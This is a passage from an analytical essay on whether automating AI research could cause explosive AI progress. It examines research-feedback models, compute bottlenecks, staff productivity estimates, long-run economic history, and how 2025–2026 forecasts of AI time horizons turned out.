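Growth then speeds up if λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling of *A* takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use.

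| λ | β | λ/β | Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 63 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 45 months |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.07 | 34 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 1.31 | 18 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the third row, that only doubles the growth rate, so crossing the threshold of 1 does not by itself produce an explosion. Growth speeds up when λ/β is greater than 1, and the difference λ − β determines how quickly.

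If the ratio stays above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the times add up to a finite total. In the third row, *A* would become infinite after about five and a half years. That can't happen, so the ratio must eventually fall below 1, but how much progress would come first is an open question.

### Estimates of the ratio

Under steady growth, as in the previous section, λ/β is the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year and research effort by about 7%, the rate at which Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling. The ratio is therefore about 5. Chip progress still didn't explode, because denser chips did not automatically supply more chip researchers. So the fact that ideas get harder to find doesn't by itself rule out an acceleration, as long as research effort can grow fast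 enough.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated the ratio for AI software, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Only language models had a 90% interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.2.

Papers are a poor measure of effort, because progress in one field often comes from another. Language models, for example, use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computation from 2022 to 2025. In logarithms, staff grew by 0.85 a year, computation by 1.3 and software efficiency by 1.1. If computation accounts for two-thirds of research spending, effort grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year, and the ratio is 1.1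 ÷ 1.15, or just under 1. This measure leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true ratio could be higher.

The last row of the table uses the average of the estimates from papers. From these values, Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. When all the later doublings are added up, the model reaches infinity after 19 months, less than two months later, which is a reason not to take its timing literally.

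The value of 1.40 for λ is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers at one moment makes progress 2.6 times as fast. One would expect crowding to make it less than twice as fast. But lowering λ to 1 while keeping the ratio of λ to β the same delays the tenfold speed-up only from 17 to 23 months. The conclusion depends much more on that ratio staying above 1 than on the individual values of λ and β.

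Part of the uncertainty is about what *A* measures. Halving the computation needed to run a model doubles the number of AI researchers. But the estimates use savings in training computation, which produce a better model rather than more copies. Nobody knows how many average researchers one brilliant researcher is worth, so the assumption that *R* rises in step with *A* could be wrong in either direction.

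### The case for a wider loop

The software loop leaves out improvements in hardware. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make each other more productive, with higher output also paying for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of research elsewhere led to infinite growth within six years.

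The small share outside software matters because the loops reinforce each other. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, a less technical piece from the research group Forethought, estimates a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, 65% for improving chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. These figures are judgements, not measured frequencies. The loops with better odds are also slower, since a company can install new software in a day but takes years to build a chip factory.

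Economists disagree about how much automating research alone would raise growth. In their review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it.

### Scarce computation

AI systems doing research would need chips for experiments, as human researchers do. In Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI estimate, research effort depends on experimental computation with an exponent of 2/3 and on labour with an exponent of 1/3. If these exponents hold, doubling the number of AI researchers while computation stays fixed raises effort by only 26%, and the ratio that decides whether growth speeds up is a third of λ/β. This lowers all their central estimates below 1, including the highest, which falls from 1.9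 to about 0.6. Given OpenAI's growth in staff and computation, the reduced ratio would exceed 1 only if software efficiency had been rising more than thirtyfold a year, compared with three- to sixfold in the mainstream estimates in the previous section.

Those exponents assume that labour can partly replace computation, with no limit on the total gain. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a company can use more of one input in place of the other. If σ is below 1, progress approaches a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. With equal weights on labour and computation, and progress proportional to effort, the ceiling is

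maximum speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

This gives a factor of 2 if σ is 0.5, 4 if it is 0.67, and 32 if it is 0.83. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the last case and quotes Epoch AI's argument that an acceleration "could only last until we become bottlenecked on compute". But a 30-fold speed-up would compress a decade of progress into four months. We can rule out a dramatic acceleration only if labour and computation are strong complements.

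In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period. If companies responded by using a lot more computation per employee, the two are probably good substitutes. The estimate was 2.6, which would allow a software-driven acceleration if λ/β is above 1.

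Whitfill and Wu's alternative model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each arithmetic operation became cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimate σ at −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero means that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. An acceleration would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

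We can't tell from the data which of these models is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computation. The number of frontier-sized experiments would then be constant, and the second estimate would depend only on headcounts and prices. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computation in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

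Henry Josephson's team at the University of Chicago found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most in large training runs also take the most computation to discover and test. But researchers already predict some results of large runs from much smaller ones, and AI might improve those predictions. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run became as informative as the full run, the same chips could do a thousand times as many experiments. That would be a one-time gain, though, and computation would later limit progress again.

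### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI could do 80% of research work instantly, while people did the other 20% as slowly as before. Research would be only five times as fast. Further improvements would make no difference until AI could take over some of the remaining work, such as choosing which problems are worth studying.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could cause a growth spurt that later fades. If training a model involves two processes that each use 1 unit of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to a tenth, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Further improvements to that process can't bring the total below 1. AI will probably help most where a computer can check the result quickly, so one process may improve greatly while the other barely changes.

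An acceleration could also be real but narrow. AI might become much better at optimizing algorithms without becoming much better at, say, biology, where tests are slow and costly. Chan and colleagues add that a large training run can take three months or more, which limits how often researchers can build a successor from scratch. They note that developers can work around this by repeatedly improving an existing model, but there is no direct evidence of how far that can go.

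Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) describe the general principle behind these limits in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Growth accelerates if doubling every input that the economy can produce more of would more than double output. If one of those inputs stops growing, the others may not be enough to sustain this, and growth slows. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but find that growth can still become explosive if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The dispute is therefore partly about how fast the last tasks will be automated, and there are hardly any data on that.

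### What a fourfold staff speed-up is worth

In February 2026, the median Anthropic researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, researchers reported being four times as productive, on average, with Mythos Preview. Todd reported that these answers started a dispute about how much AI progress as a whole had sped up.

The fourfold figure itself is disputed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true gain at about 1.6-fold. People can misjudge such gains badly. In a 2025 METR trial, software developers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and the measured effect was negative. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold.

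Anthropic's code output suggests a number in between. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI agents. In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that this implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers. If coding was half of a researcher's job and the other half didn't speed up, a standard production function gives 8^0.5, or 2.8-fold. But AI often writes more lines than a person would for the same purpose, and people now ask for code they would never have bothered to write. If half the extra code is worthless for these reasons, the gain drops to 2-fold.

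The other disagreement is over how much it helps to have faster staff when computation stays the same. The table compares Ho and Whitfill's labour exponent of one-third with the 0.55 that Tadepalli used.

| Staff productivity | Overall pace, exponent 1/3 | Overall pace, exponent 0.55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 1.6 times | 2.1 times |

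According to Todd, Greenblatt's figure gives an overall gain of about 1.2-fold, while Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold staff gain would yield an overall gain of less than twofold. So the dispute over the overall pace is narrower than the dispute over the staff gain. METR's later assessment implies that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast by October 2026. That would require a staff gain of 2.5-fold with the higher exponent and 4.6-fold with the lower one. Models had improved since the April survey, so such gains in October don't show that the staff were right in April.

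The acceleration can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to produce the next one, which none of these figures measures. Cunningham and colleagues used the ECI to estimate how much is enough. A doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. If λ/β is 1, research effort must also double, or grow by about 15% per point, measured in logarithms. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Opus 4.8. If staff productivity quadrupled over that time, it grew by only about 9% per point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by almost half, which is less than the doubling required.

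This conclusion assumes that software efficiency and research effort had both been growing threefold a year. If efficiency was growing sixfold, as Ho and colleagues more recently estimated, λ/β rises to 1.6 and the threshold falls from 15% to about 9%, the same as the observed gain. The ECI provides a rough check. It has been rising by about 15 points a year, which requires effective computation to grow about tenfold. If training computation grew fourfold, algorithms contributed a factor of only 2.4, which favours the higher threshold. If it grew just 1.6-fold, they contributed a factor of about six, which favours the lower one. The modest training runs that Anthropic disclosed make slower growth in computation more plausible, at least for Anthropic.

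Cunningham and colleagues also think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A true gain of 1.6-fold would average only 3% a point over the 16 points. But that average would not show a recent increase, and the gain per point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

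How long faster growth lasts will help distinguish a feedback loop from a one-time gain. Suppose AI raised research effort once, doubling the growth rate of software efficiency, and effort then grew at its old pace. If β is 1 and efficiency normally triples every year, half of the extra growth would disappear in four to five months and three-quarters in ten months. If β is 0.5, it would take twice as long. If Anthropic's software progress is still twice its old pace in late 2027, a single jump in productivity would explain it poorly. Repeated jumps from new models would explain it better, although buying computation faster could have the same effect.

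### World growth over the long run

Growth has raised its own rate before, and Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) explains how this could have happened over a million years of human history. More people have more ideas, which improve technology, and better technology feeds more people. Before modern times, extra food mostly led to larger populations rather than higher living standards. In the simplest version of the model, λ is 1 and β is 0, so each doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate. Kremer found that the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size until recent times.

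Kremer also compared regions that lost contact when the seas rose after the last ice age. By about 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the densest population and the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which matches their order by size, as the theory predicts. This comparison doesn't rely on estimates of ancient growth rates, but it has only a few cases, which also differed in climate, crops and animals.

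In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the most famous forecast from such a curve in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola to past population figures, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has just arrived. Population growth instead peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, and the world has a little over eight billion people. A forecast that assumed a constant growth rate would have been much more accurate. Growth slowed because families had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer turned into extra people. In Erdil and Besiroglu's terms, labour stopped being an input that the economy could produce more of.

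Economic output follows a similar pattern, though researchers disagree about its shape. Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes world output as a series of steady growth rates with sudden changes between them. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years or less under industry. Hanson suggested that another change of similar size would bring a doubling time of days or weeks. That projection is based on only two past changes, so it is much weaker evidence than even the short list of Asian growth booms.

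David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a smooth acceleration to output since 10,000 BCE and added random shocks. The median projection reached infinity in 2047. Roodman did not take this as a literal forecast. Growth in recent decades had also been slower than the model predicted. Ben Garfinkel objected to the whole approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Most figures for ancient populations are little better than guesses, so a smooth curve through them may reflect the assumptions of whoever compiled them. Garfinkel found little reliable evidence for a continuous acceleration, setting aside the burst of growth around the Industrial Revolution.

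Although the historical data are poor, growth is clearly much faster now than it was in 1500. A forecaster in 1700 who expected growth to stay near its historical average would have been badly wrong. But if Garfinkel is right, the record mostly shows one or two rare transitions, and we can't use it to estimate how likely the next one is.

### Why reinvesting countries still regress

Countries also reinvest what they earn in factories, scientific training and research, but much of this reinvestment raises the level of income without permanently raising its growth rate. If a country doubles the share of its workers who do research, its growth jumps and then fades as ideas get harder to find, leaving its technology better by a factor of 2^(λ/β). For growth to stay higher, the number of researchers would have to keep rising faster than before, and a country can't sustain that by hiring alone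 because its population limits how many it can hire. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) derives the same result in a model with saving and capital, in which population growth determines the long-run growth rate.

Technology spreads across borders, so the feedback also raises growth in many countries at once. A persistence coefficient measures only how much of a country's growth lead over the average persists, so Pritchett and Summers's regressions could have given the same results even if growth had been speeding up in every country.

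AI differs from a national economy mainly in the supply of researchers, since a developer with better software can run more AI researchers without waiting for a new generation to grow up. But AI companies copy each other, so recursive improvement could speed up the whole industry. Even then, the company with the fastest recent progress would still tend to fall back toward the others, unless it keeps its methods secret.

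## Forecasts of AI progress, tested and worked through

Several forecasters have predicted the time horizon of AI models at specific dates, and some of these predictions can now be checked. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. Most forecasts for 2025 overestimated progress, and most for 2026 underestimated it. Each forecaster had to decide how much of a recent burst of growth would last, as did anyone forecasting China's growth in 2013.

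### An S-curve with its turning point in the past

METR concluded in 2025 that the time horizon was growing exponentially. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued that the same data supported a plateau equally well. They fitted an S-curve to the 15 models that led METR's ranking when released, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The best fit had its inflection point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

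An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of an hour and a half to two hours, so the curve implies a ceiling of three to four hours.

The turning point depends heavily on how Ge and colleagues measured errors. They minimized squared errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so that each doubling counted equally. A 10% error is 14 minutes for GPT-5 and about 20 seconds for GPT-4, so after squaring, GPT-5's error counts roughly 1,500 times as much. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the models released since late 2024, and exponential growth over such a short period looks much like a straight line.

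Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for reasoning:

horizon = constant × basic ability × (1 + weight × reasoning)

In this model, basic ability passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Together they look exponential for a while because reasoning starts rising quickly just as basic ability levels off. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of S-curves keeps rising quickly until the last curve passes its turning point, and then flattens. Exponential growth can continue only if developers keep finding new components to add. Ge and colleagues left open whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning would come.

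Ge and colleagues compared the models by their typical errors, which were 5 minutes for the single S-curve, 14 for the two-part model and 18 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and it is weak evidence for a plateau because the errors mostly reflect the different fitting methods. They also tried a two-part model made of exponentials, and its typical error was 54 minutes. A plain exponential is very nearly a special case of that model, so if they had fitted both in the same way, the error of the two-part version could hardly have exceeded 18 minutes.

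New results soon contradicted the single S-curve. In December 2025, almost seven weeks before the paper's date, METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours for that result, which was too wide to settle the matter. Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 20 February 2026 at about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling implied by the S-curve.

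The two-part model's forecast stayed accurate a little longer. It followed METR's original trend closely until July 2026, when that trend gives a horizon of six or seven hours. In the model, reasoning was by then about halfway to its ceiling, so the horizon could roughly double, to perhaps 13 hours. In November, METR used longer tasks and estimated the horizons of recent models at about 40 hours.

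Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make their own. They were right about the fragility. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when only the early part of an S-curve is visible, tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. METR uses this as an argument against fitting S-curves to its data, but it also means the data can't rule out a ceiling far above today's time horizons.

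### Cotra's 24 hours

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published predictions for the end of the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the longest would be somewhat under 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance each of less than 15 hours and more than about 40.

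Cotra's forecast implies a persistence coefficient, although Cotra didn't use one. If the long-run doubling time is seven months and the recent one is 3.5 months, keeping about a quarter of the difference in growth rates gives the forecast of 24 hours. The implied coefficient of about 0.25 is close to the one for countries, which is about 0.3.

Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The new measurement was very uncertain, but there was other evidence. Of METR's 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

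Another reason was that long projects are often collections of shorter ones. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide, but a month of work can usually be split among several people. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage a much larger project by assigning parts of it to others. The time horizon could then grow faster than exponentially, although Cotra expected that some projects would still require one worker to understand the whole.

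The 40-hour figure comes from Faisal, who reported a working week for recent models. It is above Cotra's January median but close to the top of the central range, where outcomes should fall fairly often if the range is well calibrated. It is well short of 100 hours, although December is not over and the newest models may score higher. Going from 12 hours to 100 in under eleven months requires a doubling every 3.5 months, so the revision in effect extrapolated fully from an unusually high measurement.

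The starting point strongly affects how persistent the fast growth appears. From Opus 4.5 to the November result, the horizon grew about eightfold in a year, so about 0.8 of the gap between the recent and long-run growth rates remained. From Opus 4.6, it grew 3.3-fold in nine and a half months, and only about 0.3 of the gap remained. Measuring growth to the newer models' release dates, which came before METR's report, would raise both fractions.

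Cotra's other forecasts extended recent growth more directly. The ECI stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so Cotra predicted 169 by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Cotra also predicted combined revenue of $110 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The first two had nearly reached that by August.

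Another forecaster predicted in early 2026 that the doubling time would return from about 3.5 months to seven by the end of the year, because the gains from shifting computation to reinforcement learning would soon run out. METR's November estimate was still 3.6 months, though an estimate that averages over many months would be slow to show a change. The forecaster also pointed out that even a full return would preserve the earlier gains. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven, the horizon is about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been, which is equivalent to two extra years of progress at the slower rate.

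### Forecasts that were too fast

Cotra had made the opposite mistake in December 2024, when nearly all of Cotra's predictions of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were too high. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A week after the predictions, OpenAI announced a jump on it from about 2% to 24%. Cotra's revenue forecast was far too low. Cotra expected AI revenue to rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion, though the starting figure may have been an underestimate.

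Ryan Greenblatt also thought that 2025 might bring very fast progress, with a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 held the record that month at 2 hours 17 minutes, and models passed eight hours about six months later. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without the large jumps that greatly expanded training might have produced. Greenblatt had described eight hours by August as a plausible outcome, not a central forecast, so the miss counts only mildly against the reasoning.

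The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Commenters in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, compared it with results that August. The scenario had models scoring 85% by the end of the month on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, and the best score was about 75%. It also had models completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5 could complete only 25-minute tasks at that success rate, so the task length had to double about every six weeks. Progress was slower than that. At the end of the year, models could complete 4.9-hour tasks only 50% of the time, and the task length they can complete 80% of the time is always much shorter.

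The scenario's creators then became too cautious. In August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be making progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. They later inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speed-up was five months ahead of the original scenario.

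| Forecast | Date made | Predicted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark scores at the end of 2025 | December 2024 | – | Mostly lower |
| SWE-bench score in August 2025 | April 2025 | 85% | About 75% |
| Horizon in August 2025 (a plausible case) | Early 2025 | 8 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Ceiling implied by the single S-curve | February 2026 | 3–4 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| Horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |
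| Horizon at the end of 2026, revised | March 2026 | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours by November |
| ECI at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 169 | 166 so far |
| Doubling time at the end of 2026 | Early 2026 | 7 months | 3.6 months in November |

These eight rows contain much less information than eight independent tests would. All the forecasts concern the same frontier, so when progress in 2025 was slower than optimists had hoped, several optimistic forecasts were wrong at once, and the jump in February 2026 did the same to the cautious ones. The forecasts also aren't a random sample, because people mostly remember and score the striking ones.

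The table can't show whether extrapolation beats regression to the mean for AI, but it does show that individual forecasts often miss the horizon by a factor of two or three within a year. At a doubling time of 3.5 months, that error equals four to six months of progress, so a large error in the level can mean only a small error in the date.

### How long a mysterious trend should last

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranks the S-curve paper first in a list of mistaken predictions that a trend was about to flatten. The others are the solar forecasts and the United Nations' birth rate projections, which for years predicted that falling rates would level off in countries where they kept falling. Alexander argues that every exponential must flatten eventually, but not necessarily when someone analyzes it. Forecasters who understand what drives a trend should use that knowledge,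 and rely on Lindy's law only when they lack it.

The law's formula for the chance of lasting another *t* years, *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*), follows from assuming that we observe the trend at a random point in its life. Suppose the trend lasts *L* years and we observe it after *T* years. The fraction of its life already past, *T* ÷ *L*, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend survives another *t* years if *L* is greater than *T* + *t*. This happens when the fraction is below *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*), which has a probability of *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*).

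Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so *T* is 7. The chance that the trend lasts two more years is 7/9, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it lasts seven more years is one half, so the median is seven years. Alexander also calls seven years the average, but the average under this formula is infinite because a small share of trends last extremely long.

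Using the formula after learning *T* also requires assuming that, before seeing the trend, we had no idea of its timescale and thought it as likely to last one to two years as ten to twenty. Changing the starting date to 2017, Alexander's date for the first GPT model, lowers the 22% to 18%.

Which trend to count matters more. Horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but the fast pace began with reasoning models in September 2024 and is little more than two years old. Lindy's law gives it an almost even chance of ending within another two years. A forecaster can therefore accept Alexander's argument for continued progress and still doubt that horizons will keep doubling every 3.5 months. The formula also doesn't specify how a trend will end, and an even faster pace could replace the current one.

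Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a slowdown. With countries, it falls on anyone who predicts that fast growth will last, because most of a growth lead disappears within a decade. The growth booms listed earlier allow a rough test of Lindy's law. The method counted only booms that had growth above 6% and lasted at least eight years, so the law implies that half of them should have lasted at least 16. Only about a fifth did, if we join the consecutive booms in South Korea and China and allow for unfinished ones. Lindy's law would therefore have been too optimistic about fast-growing economies, but Alexander offers it only for trends that nobody understands, and for countries we have a record of how earlier booms ended.

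### A worked forecast

The forecasting formula used for countries works for the time horizon if growth is measured in logarithms. Take seven months as the long-run doubling time and 3.5 months as the recent one. The first corresponds to growth of 2^(12/7), or 3.3-fold a year, and the second to 2^(12/3.5), or 10.8-fold. Their natural logarithms are 1.19 and 2.38. With a persistence coefficient of 0.33, the forecast is

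1.19 + 0.33 × (2.38 − 1.19) = 1.58

which is growth of 4.9-fold a year.

The starting level is harder to choose because METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR added longer tasks in November, which made a later figure possible, so the forecast starts from 40 hours in November 2026.

| Persistence coefficient | Growth per year | Doubling time | November 2027 | November 2028 |
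| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.3-fold | 7 months | 130 hours | 430 hours |
| 0.33 | 4.9-fold | 5.3 months | 190 hours | 940 hours |
| 1 | 10.8-fold | 3.5 months | 430 hours | 4,600 hours |

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. On that basis, the forecasts for one year ahead range from a little over three working weeks to eleven, and those for two years ahead range from eleven working weeks to more than two years of work. Full extrapolation reaches in one year what full regression reaches in two, because its doubling time is half as long.

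The middle row assumes that growth stays at 4.9-fold in the second year. If the gap shrank to a third of its size again that year, growth would be 3.7-fold and the horizon would reach about 720 hours. The one-year period is a guess, because the coefficient for countries compares whole decades and the country data don't show how many months of AI progress correspond to a decade of economic growth.

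Averaging in logarithms is a choice, as it was for Anthropic's revenue, though logarithms are the natural scale for compound growth. Applying the coefficient of 0.33 to the yearly multiples instead gives 5.8-fold growth, and applying it to the doubling times gives 4.1-fold.

Errors in the starting level are less serious than errors in the growth rate, which compound. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28–47%, which would move the starting level from 40 hours to between 51 and 59. This would multiply every figure in the table by the same factor and, at the recent pace, bring each milestone forward by less than two months.

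The forecast applies only to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and answers a computer can check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style projections with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. The projected horizon for September 2026, at an 80% success rate, was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the figure for OpenAI's real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google's (about 9 minutes).

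The size of this gap is uncertain, because the 26.7 hours was estimated from ECI scores, not measured by METR. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did, and if that continues, the table will greatly overstate progress on messy work. Four months is too short to establish a different trend.

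### Choosing the average

A seven-month doubling time is the average over AI's own past, including the fast years that the forecast is supposed to compare with that average. The forecast could use other averages.

| Average used | Growth at that average | Forecast growth with a coefficient of 0.33 | November 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical technology (improving by 0.11 a year in logarithms) | 1.1-fold | 2.4-fold | 94 hours |
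| Time horizon since 2019 | 3.3-fold | 4.9-fold | 190 hours |
| Time horizon since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 8.0-fold | 320 hours |

The choice of average changes the one-year forecast by a factor of 3.4, about as much as moving the persistence coefficient from 0 to 1. A forecaster who argues only about how much growth persists has also chosen an average without noticing.

The first row is the least convincing. Its average for technologies comes from falling costs, and a tenfold longer task is not comparable to a tenfold cheaper solar panel. The coefficient would also be different, since technologies as varied as transistors and chemicals have shown coefficients of 0.8 to 0.9. With the same average of 0.11 and a coefficient of 0.85, the forecast rises to 7.7-fold growth. The last row has the opposite problem. Its average comes mostly from the fast period, so the forecast regresses very little.

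### Allowing for acceleration

None of these forecasts includes growth faster than the recent rate, which might happen if AI speeds up AI research. A simple way to add this is to make each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 3.5 months, the first four doublings take 3.5, 3.2, 2.8 and 2.6 months, almost exactly a year in total, and the horizon reaches 640 hours. Seven more doublings in the second year bring it to about 82,000 hours, or 41 years of work, by November 2028. The curve reaches infinity a year after that.

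Acceleration therefore makes little difference at first. After one year, the accelerating forecast is only 1.5 times as high as the forecast with a constant doubling time of 3.5 months, a difference well within METR's measurement error. After two years, it is 18 times as high. Results from late 2027 may not clearly distinguish the two forecasts.

The probability of this case is a matter of judgement. Lifland and colleagues think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. One of their methods keeps only the simulated futures in which AI has already made progress 1.7 times as fast, which brings the median date to February 2027. But their models had given that speed-up a very low probability, and METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were as low as 1.3. Keeping only the futures that match 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as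 exact. The forecast moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May.

Suppose a forecaster gives full regression a 15% chance, partial regression 30%, the recent pace 40% and acceleration 15%. The recent pace gets the largest share because the public frontier has kept it up for two years, and other weights would be just as defensible. Suppose also that within each case the actual horizon typically differs from the central figure by a factor of 1.5. In logarithms, the variance of the combined forecast is

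total variance = average variance within the cases + variance between their central figures

After one year this is 0.16 + 0.30 = 0.46, and the typical error grows from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 2. A forecaster who was sure of the recent pace would give an 80% range of about 260 to 730 hours for November 2027. The mixture gives about 120 to 720, with a median near 310. Nearly all the extra width is on the low side, because the accelerating case is still close to the recent pace by then.

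After two years, the 80% range runs from about 470 hours to almost 70,000 hours. The first term of the variance is still 0.16, but the second has grown to 2.7, so nearly all of the uncertainty is about which case is true. Better measurements of today's horizon would barely narrow the range.

The average is a poor summary of such a forecast. Weighted by these chances, the four central figures for November 2028 average about 14,500 hours, more than three times the figure for the recent pace. The accelerating case has a 15% chance but contributes 85% of that average. Raising its chance to 20% would add about 4,000 hours to the average, even with the horizon in every case unchanged.
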